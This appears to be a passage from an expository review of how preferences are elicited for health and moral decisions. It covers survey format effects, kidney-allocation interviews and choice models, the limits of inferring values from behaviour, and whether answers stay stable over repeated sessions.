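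To compare such treatments, health economists place states of health on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). In a *time trade-off*, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with an illness. Suppose a respondent is indifferent between ten years with the illness and seven healthy years. If every year counts equally, the value v of a year with the illness follows from

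10 × v = 7 × 1, so v = 0.7.

In a *standard gamble*, the same respondent chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that will either restore full health or kill her at once. Suppose she is indifferent when the treatment has an 85 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of killing her. If she weighs each outcome by its probability,

v = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

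Curing someone who would otherwise have the illness for ten years is worth three healthy years using the first value, but only one and a half using the second. A health service could therefore fund the cure or reject it depending on which question the researchers asked.

The formats give different answers because each depends on something besides the illness. The standard gamble also measures willingness to risk death. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to a risk of immediate death, even though surgery might have given them a longer life. Such patients accept the gamble only if the risk is small, which pushes the value of the illness up towards 1. Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that one reason is loss aversion, the tendency to respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A respondent who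 takes her present state as the starting point sees death as a loss and the cure as a gain.

The time trade-off involves no gamble, but her answer depends on how she feels about the distant future. The years she gives up are the last three of the ten. If those years matter less to her than the next few, she will give them up more readily, and her answer will make the illness look worse than she thinks it is.

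A person could give both answers without changing her view of how bad the illness is. If each later year matters 5 percent less to her than the year before, seven healthy years are worth 75 percent as much to her as ten, so her time trade-off implies a value of 0.75. If losses also count twice as much as gains in the gamble, she is indifferent when 0.85 × (1 − v) = 0.15 × 2 × v, which gives v = 0.74, almost the same value as the time trade-off.

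However, the corrections are guesses. A value of 0.80 fits the same two answers if each later year matters 10 percent less and losses count 1.4 times as much. To find out which value is right, the researcher would have to measure her attitudes to time and risk separately, using more questions whose format could also affect her answers.

### When people have to choose

In the Moral Machine study of self-driving cars, people had to choose which of two groups to spare. From their choices, Awad and his co-authors concluded that people want cars to favour, for example, the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this finding depended on people having no way to ask for equal treatment.

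Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should treat different groups, one feature at a time. For example, some had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7 percent of them saved women. Others could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally, and 97.9 percent of them did.

These results are compatible. Someone who thinks sex should make no difference still has to choose if the survey requires an answer, and a slight leaning or a familiar convention is enough to settle the choice. If most people lean the same way, the result looks like a strong shared preference.

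Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the wording of Bigman and Gray's third option gave it an unfair advantage. The first two options mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. They point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before. It was still 92.6 percent for sex, but 53.1 percent now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

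Awad and colleagues also used a third format, in which users who had judged the Moral Machine scenarios could then set a slider for each of nine features, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, clear preferences remained for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over those who weren't. For sex, fitness and two other features on which the scenarios had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. The formats clearly conflicted on social status, since people had tended to save those of higher status in the scenarios but mostly chose equality on the sliders. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the settings towards those choices. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the relevant slider, though they too may have moved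 it less than they would have from a neutral start.

A person may decline to choose because she thinks the rule should be equal treatment, or because she can't make up her mind about a particular case. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues studied the second reason in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), using 15 pairs of kidney patients. Sixty participants had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also flip a coin.

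| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People in the second group chose the coin for about 30 percent of their answers. Splitting these answers evenly between the two patients, as if they seemed equally deserving, gives the more popular patient 77 percent of the votes, compared with 83 percent when people had to choose. Ignoring the coin flips gives 89 percent. McElfresh and colleagues found that both results differed significantly from the forced-choice result, although each person gave 15 answers, and a test that treats those answers as independent will overstate the certainty. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, which means that many people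 who preferred to flip a coin did lean toward one patient.

McElfresh and colleagues discuss several reasons why people may be unable to choose between two patients. The patients may seem too similar to separate, or both may seem so deserving or so undeserving that choosing feels wrong. Each may be better in some respect, and the respondent can't settle the conflict. Some people also don't want to "play god" and would like someone else to take responsibility.

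These reasons lead to different models. If people flip a coin when the patients seem similar, the logit model needs only one more number, λ, which measures how attractive the coin is:

P(coin) = exp(λ) / [exp(λ) + exp(D) + exp(−D)].

D is the difference in utility between the patients. When λ is 1, a respondent flips a coin 58 percent of the time if D is zero and 27 percent of the time if D is 2. In the conflict-based model, a coin flip becomes less likely only when one patient is better on every attribute, so a respondent may often flip a coin between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, however far apart their total utilities are.

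How indecision is interpreted can decide who gets the kidney. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people vote between two patients, and the first wins 10 to 6. When they can abstain, the first patient gets 4 votes, the second gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. If the undecided votes are split evenly, the second patient wins. The problem rarely arises with language models because, as Dickerson and colleagues found, they seldom choose a coin flip even when it is offered.

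### What better design can fix

Defenders of written scenarios can accept all of these results and reply that researchers need better surveys, pretested to catch misleading descriptions. In another experiment, Macchi and Zulato asked 430 people who had read about deaths after lung cancer treatment whether the numbers were correct. With the original wording, 52 percent thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 percent for each of two clearer versions. A researcher who asked a small trial group the same question would know to rewrite the description before running the full survey.

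Using several formats shows which conclusions depend on the question. The preference for saving more lives appeared in the Moral Machine scenarios, on its sliders and in Bigman and Gray's survey, so it is unlikely to result from any one format. The preference for people of high status disappeared when the format changed. Awad and colleagues think the scenarios may have exposed a bias that people would not want a car to act on, and a single format could not have revealed this conflict between the answers. Letting people decline to choose, and asking them why they declined, would also distinguish those who want equal treatment from those who can't decide.

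Even with these changes, every question still has a format. An opt-out also has to be worded, and Bigman and Gray's results changed when the wording of theirs did. A description also can't include everything. Awad and colleagues write that each additional feature exponentially increases the number of respondents a typical survey needs. That is true if the researcher wants to allow for every combination of features. A model that adds up a separate weight for each feature needs far fewer respondents, but not everyone decides that way.

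Clearer writing also can't settle which of two accurate descriptions reveals what someone really prefers. Tversky and Kahneman compare choice with vision. A white circle still looks round and white from an angle in dim light, because the visual system corrects for both, but people don't automatically convert survival and mortality figures into a common form. A researcher can show both sets of figures side by side, but if a respondent wavers between them, the researcher can't tell from the figures which reaction to trust. Awad and colleagues accept that different formats may reflect a single stable set of preferences, or may draw out different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled. In the second case, averaging the results across formats would not measure a view that the respondent already held.

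## What do the choices hide about how and why people decide?

An answer to a kidney question shows which patient someone picked, but not how they decided. To study this, Keswani and colleagues held their twenty interviews with members of the US public between January and July 2024. Participants imagined joining a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features of a patient should count, then thought aloud while choosing between the patients in three pairs. The researchers tailored the first pair to each participant, so that the patients differed only in two features the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone. In one, 14 of the twenty participants chose patient A, and in the other, 12 did.

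### How people said they decided

Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute before using it. Three of them considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do, so she didn't want to weigh one against the other. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. A model that gives every year of waiting the same weight can't represent this, because it treats the step from one year to two as equal to the step from four to five.

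Participants also simplified the comparison by disregarding some attributes. Most ignored hours of work, which they thought irrelevant, and seven ignored differences that seemed too small to matter. One of the seven dismissed a two-year difference in time on the waiting list and based the decision on a difference of five years of life.

Many participants ranked the remaining attributes. One always looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Eight people decided at least one difficult pair by a single attribute, though they didn't all use the same one. Four others counted points. One gave a patient three points for more dependents, more years of life and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two points for a longer wait and more hours of work. He then checked that the attributes he cared about most favored the patient with more points.

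How much an attribute mattered sometimes depended on the others. Two participants would count children only if they were young. Another gave the waiting list more weight in one pair of patients than in a second pair because the patients in the first pair were more alike in every other way.

Near the end of the interview, participants rated how well each of five strategies described what they had done. Most chose the strategy of giving each attribute a priority weight and comparing the totals. This is some support for the weighted sum, but when interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only which attributes mattered more. They had also just described thresholds and pruning, which a plain weighted sum leaves out.

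The interviews also showed that people can care about the same attribute for different reasons. Some participants counted drinking against a patient because it suggested that he might not look after the new kidney. Others held him responsible for damaging the old one. Suppose two respondents hold these views and a choice model gives both a weight of −0.4 per daily drink. If a patient used to drink heavily but has completed treatment and been sober for years, the first respondent no longer has a reason to count the drinking against him, but the second still does. A model given only how much he drank before diagnosis will make the same prediction for both.

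Participants also cared about waiting time for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought of the years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in turn. They would disagree about someone who has waited a long time but is still fairly well.

Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview.

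Twenty interviews can show that a strategy exists, but not how common it is. The participants were all recruited online, 13 were women and four were men, and on average they leaned liberal. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't detect considerations people left unspoken, so the ten people counted as using a threshold don't include anyone who used one without saying so. Explaining a choice aloud may also make it sound more orderly than it was. Three pairs are too few to check whether the rule a person described would predict her choices.

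### Different rules, same answers

A weighted sum often fits people's answers well even when they use rules like these. Suppose a respondent gives priority to a patient with any dependents over a patient with none. If both have dependents, or neither does, she picks the one who would gain more years of life. A weighted sum that gives seven points per dependent and one point per year could explain all her answers to the first five questions below.

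| | Patient A | Patient B | Her rule picks | Weighted sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 dependent, 10 years | 0 dependents, 15 years | A | A (17 to 15) |
| Question 2 | 2 dependents, 5 years | 0 dependents, 15 years | A | A (19 to 15) |
| Question 3 | 0 dependents, 15 years | 0 dependents, 10 years | A | A (15 to 10) |
| Question 4 | 2 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 20 years | B | B (24 to 27) |
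| Question 5 | 1 dependent, 15 years | 2 dependents, 5 years | A | A (22 to 19) |
| New case | 2 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 15 years | B | A (24 to 22) |

The new case is ordinary, since both patients have numbers of dependents and years of life that already appeared in the survey. The choice of seven points didn't cause the error either, because any weight between five and ten points per dependent fits the five answers and results in A getting the kidney in the new case.

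If the survey had included the new case, no weighted sum would have fitted all six answers. A logit model would still have produced weights, but it would have attributed the sixth answer to the error term.

### Models that bend the attributes first

One remedy is to let the model transform each attribute before adding anything up. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace each weight with a curve, h, that gives a score to every value of the attribute. The advantage of A over B is then

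D = [h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + …

where a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first attribute, a₂ and b₂ their values on the second, and so on. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary weighted sum. In the example above, a curve that jumps by 12 points at the first dependent and stays flat afterwards reproduces all six of the respondent's choices. The researchers require each curve to go only up or only down, so that more years of life can't help a patient at first and then count against him.

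Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how people compare options. They assume that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, and that the chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. In a logit model, for example, if people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C equally often, they choose A over C 88 percent of the time. The researchers also assume that the effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effect of changing each alone, but they relax this assumption in a second version, in which one attribute can alter the curves for the others.

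They tested the models on 55 people who had answered an average of more than 300 kidney questions, fitting a separate model to each person. They also simulated five decision-makers that followed rules taken from the interviews. Each model learned from 70 percent of a decision-maker's answers and predicted the rest.

| Model | Survey of 15 people | Survey of 40 people | Simulated rule-followers | What a reader can see |
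|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with a weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% | One weight per attribute |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% | One or more curves per attribute |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% | A chain of yes-or-no questions |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% | Almost nothing directly |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% | Almost nothing directly |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better than the weighted sum in the smaller survey, and one percentage point better in the larger one. That gain is far smaller than the spread in each model's accuracy, about five points. For the simulated decision-makers, the gain was four points, and their thresholds were often too sharp for a straight line to fit.

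The gain may be small partly because the surveys used few values for each attribute. Patients had zero, one or two dependents, so the curve for dependents has only three points, and a straight line can't be far from it. If patients had up to six dependents, it would be much harder to use one weight to describe a respondent who cares only whether a patient has any.

The stronger case for the two-stage model is the detail it gives about how a person decides. For one participant, the curves indicated that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents. The ordinary weights showed that dependents and drinking mattered to this person and crimes did not, but missed both details. Accuracy was 78 percent with the curves and 76 percent without them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the predictions alone give little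 reason to believe the curves.

The simulated decision-makers are better evidence because their rules are known. One gave a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having dependents and a point for having waited more than six years, plus random noise. The fitted curves rose at the first dependent and after the sixth year, as they should. But the two-stage model was right 76 percent of the time and the weighted sum 74 percent, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that the weighted sum had the wrong rule.

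Some strategies from the interviews don't fit the two-stage model either. The model scores each patient separately, but someone who ignores small differences, or counts how many attributes favour each patient, compares the two patients directly. Suppose patient A has two dependents, would gain ten years and has waited one year. Patient B has one dependent, would gain five years and has waited five. Patient C has no dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited three. A person who counts attributes will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one. No set of scores can produce this cycle. A model fitted to these choices would score the three patients about equally, as if she had no preference, even though she never hesitated. The two-stage model beat both the weighted sum and the neural network for every simulated decision-maker except the one, out of five, that counted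 attributes in this way.

### Machine learning without a formula

Another remedy is to let flexible methods such as neural networks learn the pattern from the data, instead of choosing a formula in advance. These methods can also use text, such as the reasons people write down. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and argued that standard choice models are risky for moral decisions. These models add up pros and cons, but people facing a moral choice often rely on rules of thumb, emotions or convictions about rights. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because the patient has a right to care, even though treating someone else would do more good overall.

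Smeele and colleagues conclude that machine learning predicts choices more accurately, but they included machine-learning studies of any kind of choice because they expected that nobody had yet adapted these methods to moral decisions. In the kidney surveys, the neural network and the random forest both did slightly worse than the weighted sum on real answers. Each had on average fewer than 300 answers per person to learn from, and flexible methods usually need more data because they assume less. They might do better if they learned from thousands of people at once, but the model would then describe the group more than any one member.

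Flexible models don't provide a readable account of the trade-offs. The random forest in this case predicts which patient a respondent would choose by taking a vote among a hundred decision trees, so there is no weight to look up for a year of life or a daily drink. A researcher can change one attribute at a time and see how the prediction changes, but the effect of an extra drink may be different for every patient. Smeele and colleagues propose combining the approaches, for instance by using machine learning to find the right formula for a choice model. If a neural network's predictions changed sharply between patients with no dependents and patients with one, a researcher could build that step into a model that people can read.

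A hospital may need to understand how a model works more than it needs one or two extra points of accuracy. One of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. A model can match her choices on nine pairs out of ten and still reach them in a way she would reject.

### Values or mistakes?

Better models can describe more of what people do, but even a complete description may not show what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this argument about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. The argument also applies to survey answers.

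Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in terms of her values, R, and a "planner", p, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if he could predict what she would do in every situation, he still couldn't work out R, because for any values there is some planner that would turn them into the same behaviour.

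For example, a respondent might always choose the patient who would gain more years of life. Each row below gives an explanation that fits all her choices so far and will fit any future ones.

| What she values | How she turns her values into choices |
|---|---|
| More years of life | She chooses what she values |
| Fewer years of life | She always chooses the opposite of what she values |
| Nothing about the patients | She picks the larger number in that row out of habit |

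The logit model also relies on an assumption that researchers can't test from choices alone. They take its scale parameter, μ, to be positive, which means that people tend to choose what they value more. If μ could be negative, a researcher could reverse its sign and the sign of every weight without changing any predicted probability.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits gives scientists little reason to choose the first row over the reversed explanation, even though only the first row seems sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the program for the reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the program for the normal one.

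An explanation that contains no values can be simpler than a realistic account of what someone values, because it only has to specify what she does. The realistic account also has to identify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, experiments have found that people offer more or less for a product depending on the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a buyer would have to separate the effect of the digits on her offer from how much she wants the product, and that effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account needs this information in addition to everything required to predict her behaviour, so a preference for short programs may favour explanations without values.

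Simplicity can't rule out the explanation that people act purely from habit. A program containing people's values and biases may be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, far shorter than a list of everything they do. But a programmer could use that program to generate the behaviour and then label the result as pure habit, which takes only a few more lines in any ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that simplicity favours habit over the realistic account with values and biases, but this is less certain. They call it a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as the fact that people disagree about what counts as rational.

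The result matters for an AI system that acts on the values it infers. If only a person's behaviour limits what their values might be, then whatever the system does, its failure will be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some values that fit that behaviour. Collecting more behaviour would not help, because the result holds even if the system knows all of it.

### What a few assumptions can do

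Like everyone else, Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that the respondent secretly wants patients to die sooner and keeps getting it wrong. They argue that people rule this out using assumptions about one another, and that these "normative assumptions" can't come from the behaviour alone.

Survey researchers already rely on such assumptions, and many are hard to dispute. When Freedman and colleagues swapped the patients' positions on the screen for half of their respondents, they assumed, though no answer could prove it, that a tendency to pick the top patient was a mistake and not something people valued. Others are more contested. For instance, calling the preference for high-status people in the Moral Machine scenarios a bias means trusting the same users' slider settings over their choices.

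Armstrong and Mindermann hope to work out the rest from a few minimal assumptions and enough data. They describe earlier research that estimated people's preferences together with specific biases, such as the tendency to give too much weight to the near future. The common assumption that all mistakes are random is simpler, but it fails when someone keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a respondent thinks "years on the waiting list" means how long a patient still has to wait, and she wants to help whoever would otherwise wait longest. She will choose the patients with the larger number, but not because of how long they have already waited. Asking her a thousand questions would give a more precise estimate of the weight she puts on that number, but it wouldn't show that she had misunderstood it.

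A researcher who asked her to explain one of her choices would quickly discover the mistake. Asking people for their reasons can therefore help when collecting more choices can't, as when Macchi and Zulato asked people whether the lung cancer figures were correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies at least partly to the reasons people give, since what people say is also behaviour, and a researcher has to assume that they are honest and know why they chose as they did. People's opinions of their own rationality can also shift. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Still, assuming that most people can explain a simple choice fairly well is modest, and it rules out many strange explanations.

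A fitted weight shows what a person values only if we also know what mistakes she made. Suppose a respondent's choices give a weight of 0.10 per year on the waiting list. If she read the table correctly, she wants to reward patients for having waited. If she misread it, she wants to spare them from waiting longer, and a hospital that used the weight would favour the wrong patients by her standards.

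### Hiding a motive

Caspar Chorus, who co-wrote the machine-learning review, has studied people who break an even more basic assumption, that they choose what they prefer. A politician or a member of a hospital committee may want to hide what she cares about, which Chorus and his co-authors call *obfuscation*. In their model, the decision-maker imagines an onlooker who updates his beliefs about her motives after seeing her choice, and she picks the option that leaves him most uncertain.

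For example, an onlooker might think a committee member is equally likely to care most about years of life or about dependents. Patient A would gain the most years, patient B has the most dependents, and patient C is in the middle on both. Suppose someone who cares most about years would pick A 80 percent of the time, C 15 percent and B 5 percent, while someone who cares most about dependents would pick B 80 percent of the time, C 15 percent and A 5 percent.

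If she picks A, the onlooker can be 94 percent sure that she cares about years of life, because 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94. If she picks C, he is still at 50 percent. The model measures his uncertainty by its *entropy*, which is highest when the possible motives seem equally likely. With two motives, the maximum is 1 bit. His uncertainty stays at that maximum if she picks C and drops to about 0.32 bits if she picks A or B. Someone who wants to hide her motive will therefore pick C.

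A researcher who fitted an ordinary choice model to many decisions like this would conclude that she gives moderate weight to both attributes, when she might care very strongly about only one. The estimated weights would describe how she wants to be seen, and might change completely if she could vote in secret.

It is unclear how often people hide their preferences in surveys. Chorus and his co-authors tested their idea with a game that rewarded players for hiding their preferences, which can show whether people are able to do it but not how often they choose to. An anonymous respondent has little reason to hide her views on kidney patients from a computer. The pressure is greater in an interview, where she has to explain to a stranger why she marked someone down for being obese. This is a drawback of using interviews to correct the faults of surveys.

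### Preferences made while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever the question makes easy to use, instead of looking up a value they already hold. Much of his evidence came from pairs of bets. Many people would rather play a bet with a high chance of a modest prize than one with a low chance of a large prize, yet they put a higher price on the second bet. When people choose, they seem to focus on the chance of winning. When they set a price, they seem to start from the prize, which is also an amount of money.

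The same thing could happen with kidneys. A researcher might tell a respondent that one patient has two dependents and would gain ten years of life, and ask how many years a patient without dependents would have to gain to have an equal claim to the kidney. If she says 16, her answer implies that each dependent is worth three years. Later she has to choose between the first patient and one with no dependents who would gain 18 years. Her earlier answer implies that she should choose the second patient, but she chooses the first, because the dependents stand out when she has to pick a person and the years stand out when she has to fill in a number. Her choice implies that each dependent is worth at least four years.

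If she had a settled view, at least one of these answers would be wrong, and the researcher could try to find out which. But if Slovic is right, she had no exact trade-off in mind before the first question, and she formed each answer in response to the question she was asked.

One participant interviewed by Keswani and colleagues had said that hours of work shouldn't matter in choosing who gets a transplant. While comparing two patients, he noticed that being able to work might show how good a patient's life would be after the transplant, and he began to count it. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues see this as people learning and forming their preferences as they go. But the first participant may already have cared about quality of life and only then seen that hours of work could indicate it. In that case, his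 view of the facts would have changed but his values would not.

If the participant was discovering what he already valued, the answers he gave after thinking are better evidence than his earlier ones, which a researcher could reasonably discard. If he was constructing a preference, a different pair or a different interviewer might have led him to a different one, and his fitted weight for hours of work partly reflects the interview.

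Slovic claimed only that people often construct their preferences, and some views in the interviews do look firm. Almost everyone said without prompting that race, gender and religion should play no part in who gets a kidney. Someone can be certain of that and still have no idea how many extra years of life should outweigh having a second child. A fitted model uses a single number for each view, whether the person has held it for decades or worked it out a minute ago.

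## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

If people often construct a preference while answering, as Slovic argued, they may construct a different one when asked again. Researchers can check by showing the same people the same pair of patients several times over days or weeks. Some changes of answer are harmless, because the logit model allows for wavering between patients whose utilities are close. Changes in the utilities themselves between sessions are a problem for the method.

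### Six pairs, shown up to ten times

Keswani and colleagues tested this in the survey that supplied the eight-attribute pair of kidney patients. They asked people to complete five online sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. They shuffled the order of the attributes and switched the patients' positions at random so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

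The six pairs varied in how much the attributes conflicted. In one of the easiest, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B 10, but the other seven attributes all favoured B. In a harder pair, four attributes were equal, A had the better record on drinking and crime, and B had three dependents and a healthier weight. The hardest pairs had four attributes in favour of each patient.

For each person and pair, the researchers calculated

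response stability = (times she chose her usual patient) / (times she saw the pair),

where her usual patient is the one she chose at least half of the time. If she saw a pair ten times and chose A eight times, her response stability is 0.8 and her response instability is 20 percent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent, and it was lowest for the two pairs with the least conflict.

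People are less consistent than these figures suggest. A respondent who has an 80 percent chance of choosing A each time will give two different answers 32 percent of the time when asked twice. The measure also can't fall below 50 percent. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would usually favour one patient by luck, and would score 62 percent on average over ten answers. An instability of 20 percent is therefore more than half the 38 percent that coin tossing would produce.

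Keswani and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with unstable answers. They measured a pair's difficulty for each participant by how close the two patients' utilities were, using weights fitted to that participant's answers to the other pairs. Answers were less stable when the utilities were closer. They were also less stable when reaction times were longer, though this link was modest, and among people whose choices depended on more attributes.

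The researchers conclude that instability is more than random noise, because it is associated with how people deliberate. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for that, because random errors of a constant size would also reverse close decisions more often than clear ones. The link with reaction time is more informative, because if rushing caused most of the changes, the quickest participants should have been the least stable, and they weren't.

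Repeating a pair can also show where a choice model's uncertainty comes from. Suppose a model gives option A a 60 percent chance, but the respondent chooses A all ten times. If she were wavering with those odds, that would happen about six times in a thousand. It is much more likely that she consistently follows a rule the model's weighted sum has missed.

### Do the weights change too?

A respondent could waver over close pairs and still have the same weights throughout. To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions matched. *Model stability* is that agreement, corrected for the matches expected by chance:

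MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree if each predicted A just as often but at random. If two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and each predicts A half the time, p_exp is 0.5 and model stability is 0.7.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), but it differed greatly between people. The researchers split the 404 participants they analysed at the median of each of the two stability measures. Of these, 147 were in the stable half on both measures, 153 were in the unstable half on both, and 104 were stable on one and unstable on the other.

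These groups seemed to change in different ways. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, giving more weight to whatever mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both measures used many attributes throughout but kept changing how much each one counted. A third group often changed their answers to the repeated pairs while their fitted models stayed much the same, as one would expect if their weights were steady and many of their choices were close.

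Instability also made people harder to predict, because no model can match two contradictory answers to the same question. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For a language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was five points. The pooled model was less accurate than the individual ones in every group, so one person's changes of mind reduced its accuracy less.

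The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, in batches of ten questions. For the group unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with distance from the training session. The rise was statistically significant in three cases out of four and just short of significance in the fourth. Some extra error was inevitable, since the researchers had chosen this group partly because its session models disagreed. But if the participants' answers had only varied randomly around fixed weights, the error would have been high from the start and stayed level. The rise suggests that something about their decisions was drifting, although growing tiredness could produce the same pattern.

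### Who was left to measure

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The results describe only the 404 people (29 percent of those who started) who provided at least three valid sessions, and the results for the longest intervals describe only the 132 (9 percent) who completed all five.

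People who return for a third session of 60 similar questions are probably more patient and interested than people who don't. If such people also give steadier answers, the true rate of instability among everyone who started was higher than 6 to 20 percent. The bias could also run the other way, because someone who settles on a simple rule and applies it quickly may find it easier to finish. We can't tell from these rates, since a person who leaves after one session has given at most two answers to each repeated pair.

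Ordinary surveys ask everyone once and use all the answers that pass a basic check, so their data include people who would have dropped out of a repeated survey. Nobody knows how stable those people's answers are. The study also covered less than two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. It included only members of the public, and transplant doctors might answer differently.

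### An earlier study with ten sessions

The survey followed the design of a smaller project by Kyle Boerstler and his co-authors, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which had more sessions per person. In two studies, they asked participants to judge 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. One study described patients by four attributes, and its analysis included 19 of the 30 people recruited. The other used five attributes and included 52 of 82. Everyone included had given at least 300 answers.

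In the larger study, three of the six repeated pairs were easy. Over 99 percent of all choices in each favoured the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, and people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. That is within the range Keswani and colleagues later found with nearly eight times as many people. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

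Two pairs of patients from this study suggest what makes a decision unstable. The patients in each pair differed on all five attributes, so there was the same amount to compare in both.

| | Clear pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | A 20, B 5 | A 25, B 20 |
| Elderly dependents | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | A 5, B 3 | A 5, B 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | A 30, B 40 | A 10, B 30 |
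| Weight | A normal, B overweight | A normal, B overweight |
| Choices in favour of A | 99.2% | 63.2% |
| Average response stability | 99.0% | 85.8% |

The number of differences between the two patients evidently mattered less to the stability of answers than whether those differences added up to a clear advantage for one patient. Across the three divisive pairs, a participant's answers were more stable when her fitted utilities for the two patients were further apart.

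Accidental clicks don't seem to explain the changes. After each choice in the larger study, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time. On the divisive pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for their other answers.

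Boerstler and colleagues also compared logit models fitted to different sessions. Two models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, agreed on 83 percent of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 78 percent, so participants seemed only slightly more similar to themselves than to strangers. But the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person used only one session each. The sixty answers in a session give only rough estimates of the weights, which lowers the agreement even for someone whose values never change.

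To allow for this, the researchers simulated respondents who always applied one fixed rule, first comparing time on the waiting list, then dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these respondents agreed 89 percent of the time. The researchers took the gap between 89 and 83 percent as evidence that real participants change how they decide. The gap shows that real participants are less consistent than the simulated ones, but a person with fixed weights who sometimes reverses a close decision would also fall short of 89 percent. A better comparison would use simulated respondents who have fixed weights and change their answers as often as the participants did.

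Inconsistent answers matter more when a model describes one person than when it guides a policy for many. Suppose 70 percent of people usually prefer patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15 percent of the time. A large survey would find 64 percent in favour of A, which understates the majority but leads to the same policy. A model of one person can't average out her inconsistencies using other people's answers. Asking her only easy questions wouldn't solve the problem, because the close pairs on which she wavers reveal the most about her trade-offs.

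### Treatment at the end of life

Doctors have faced the same question for longer. An *advance directive* is a document in which a person states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It helps only if the preferences in it are still accurate when someone reads it, perhaps years later. *Advance care planning* is the wider process of thinking about these decisions and discussing them with family and doctors.

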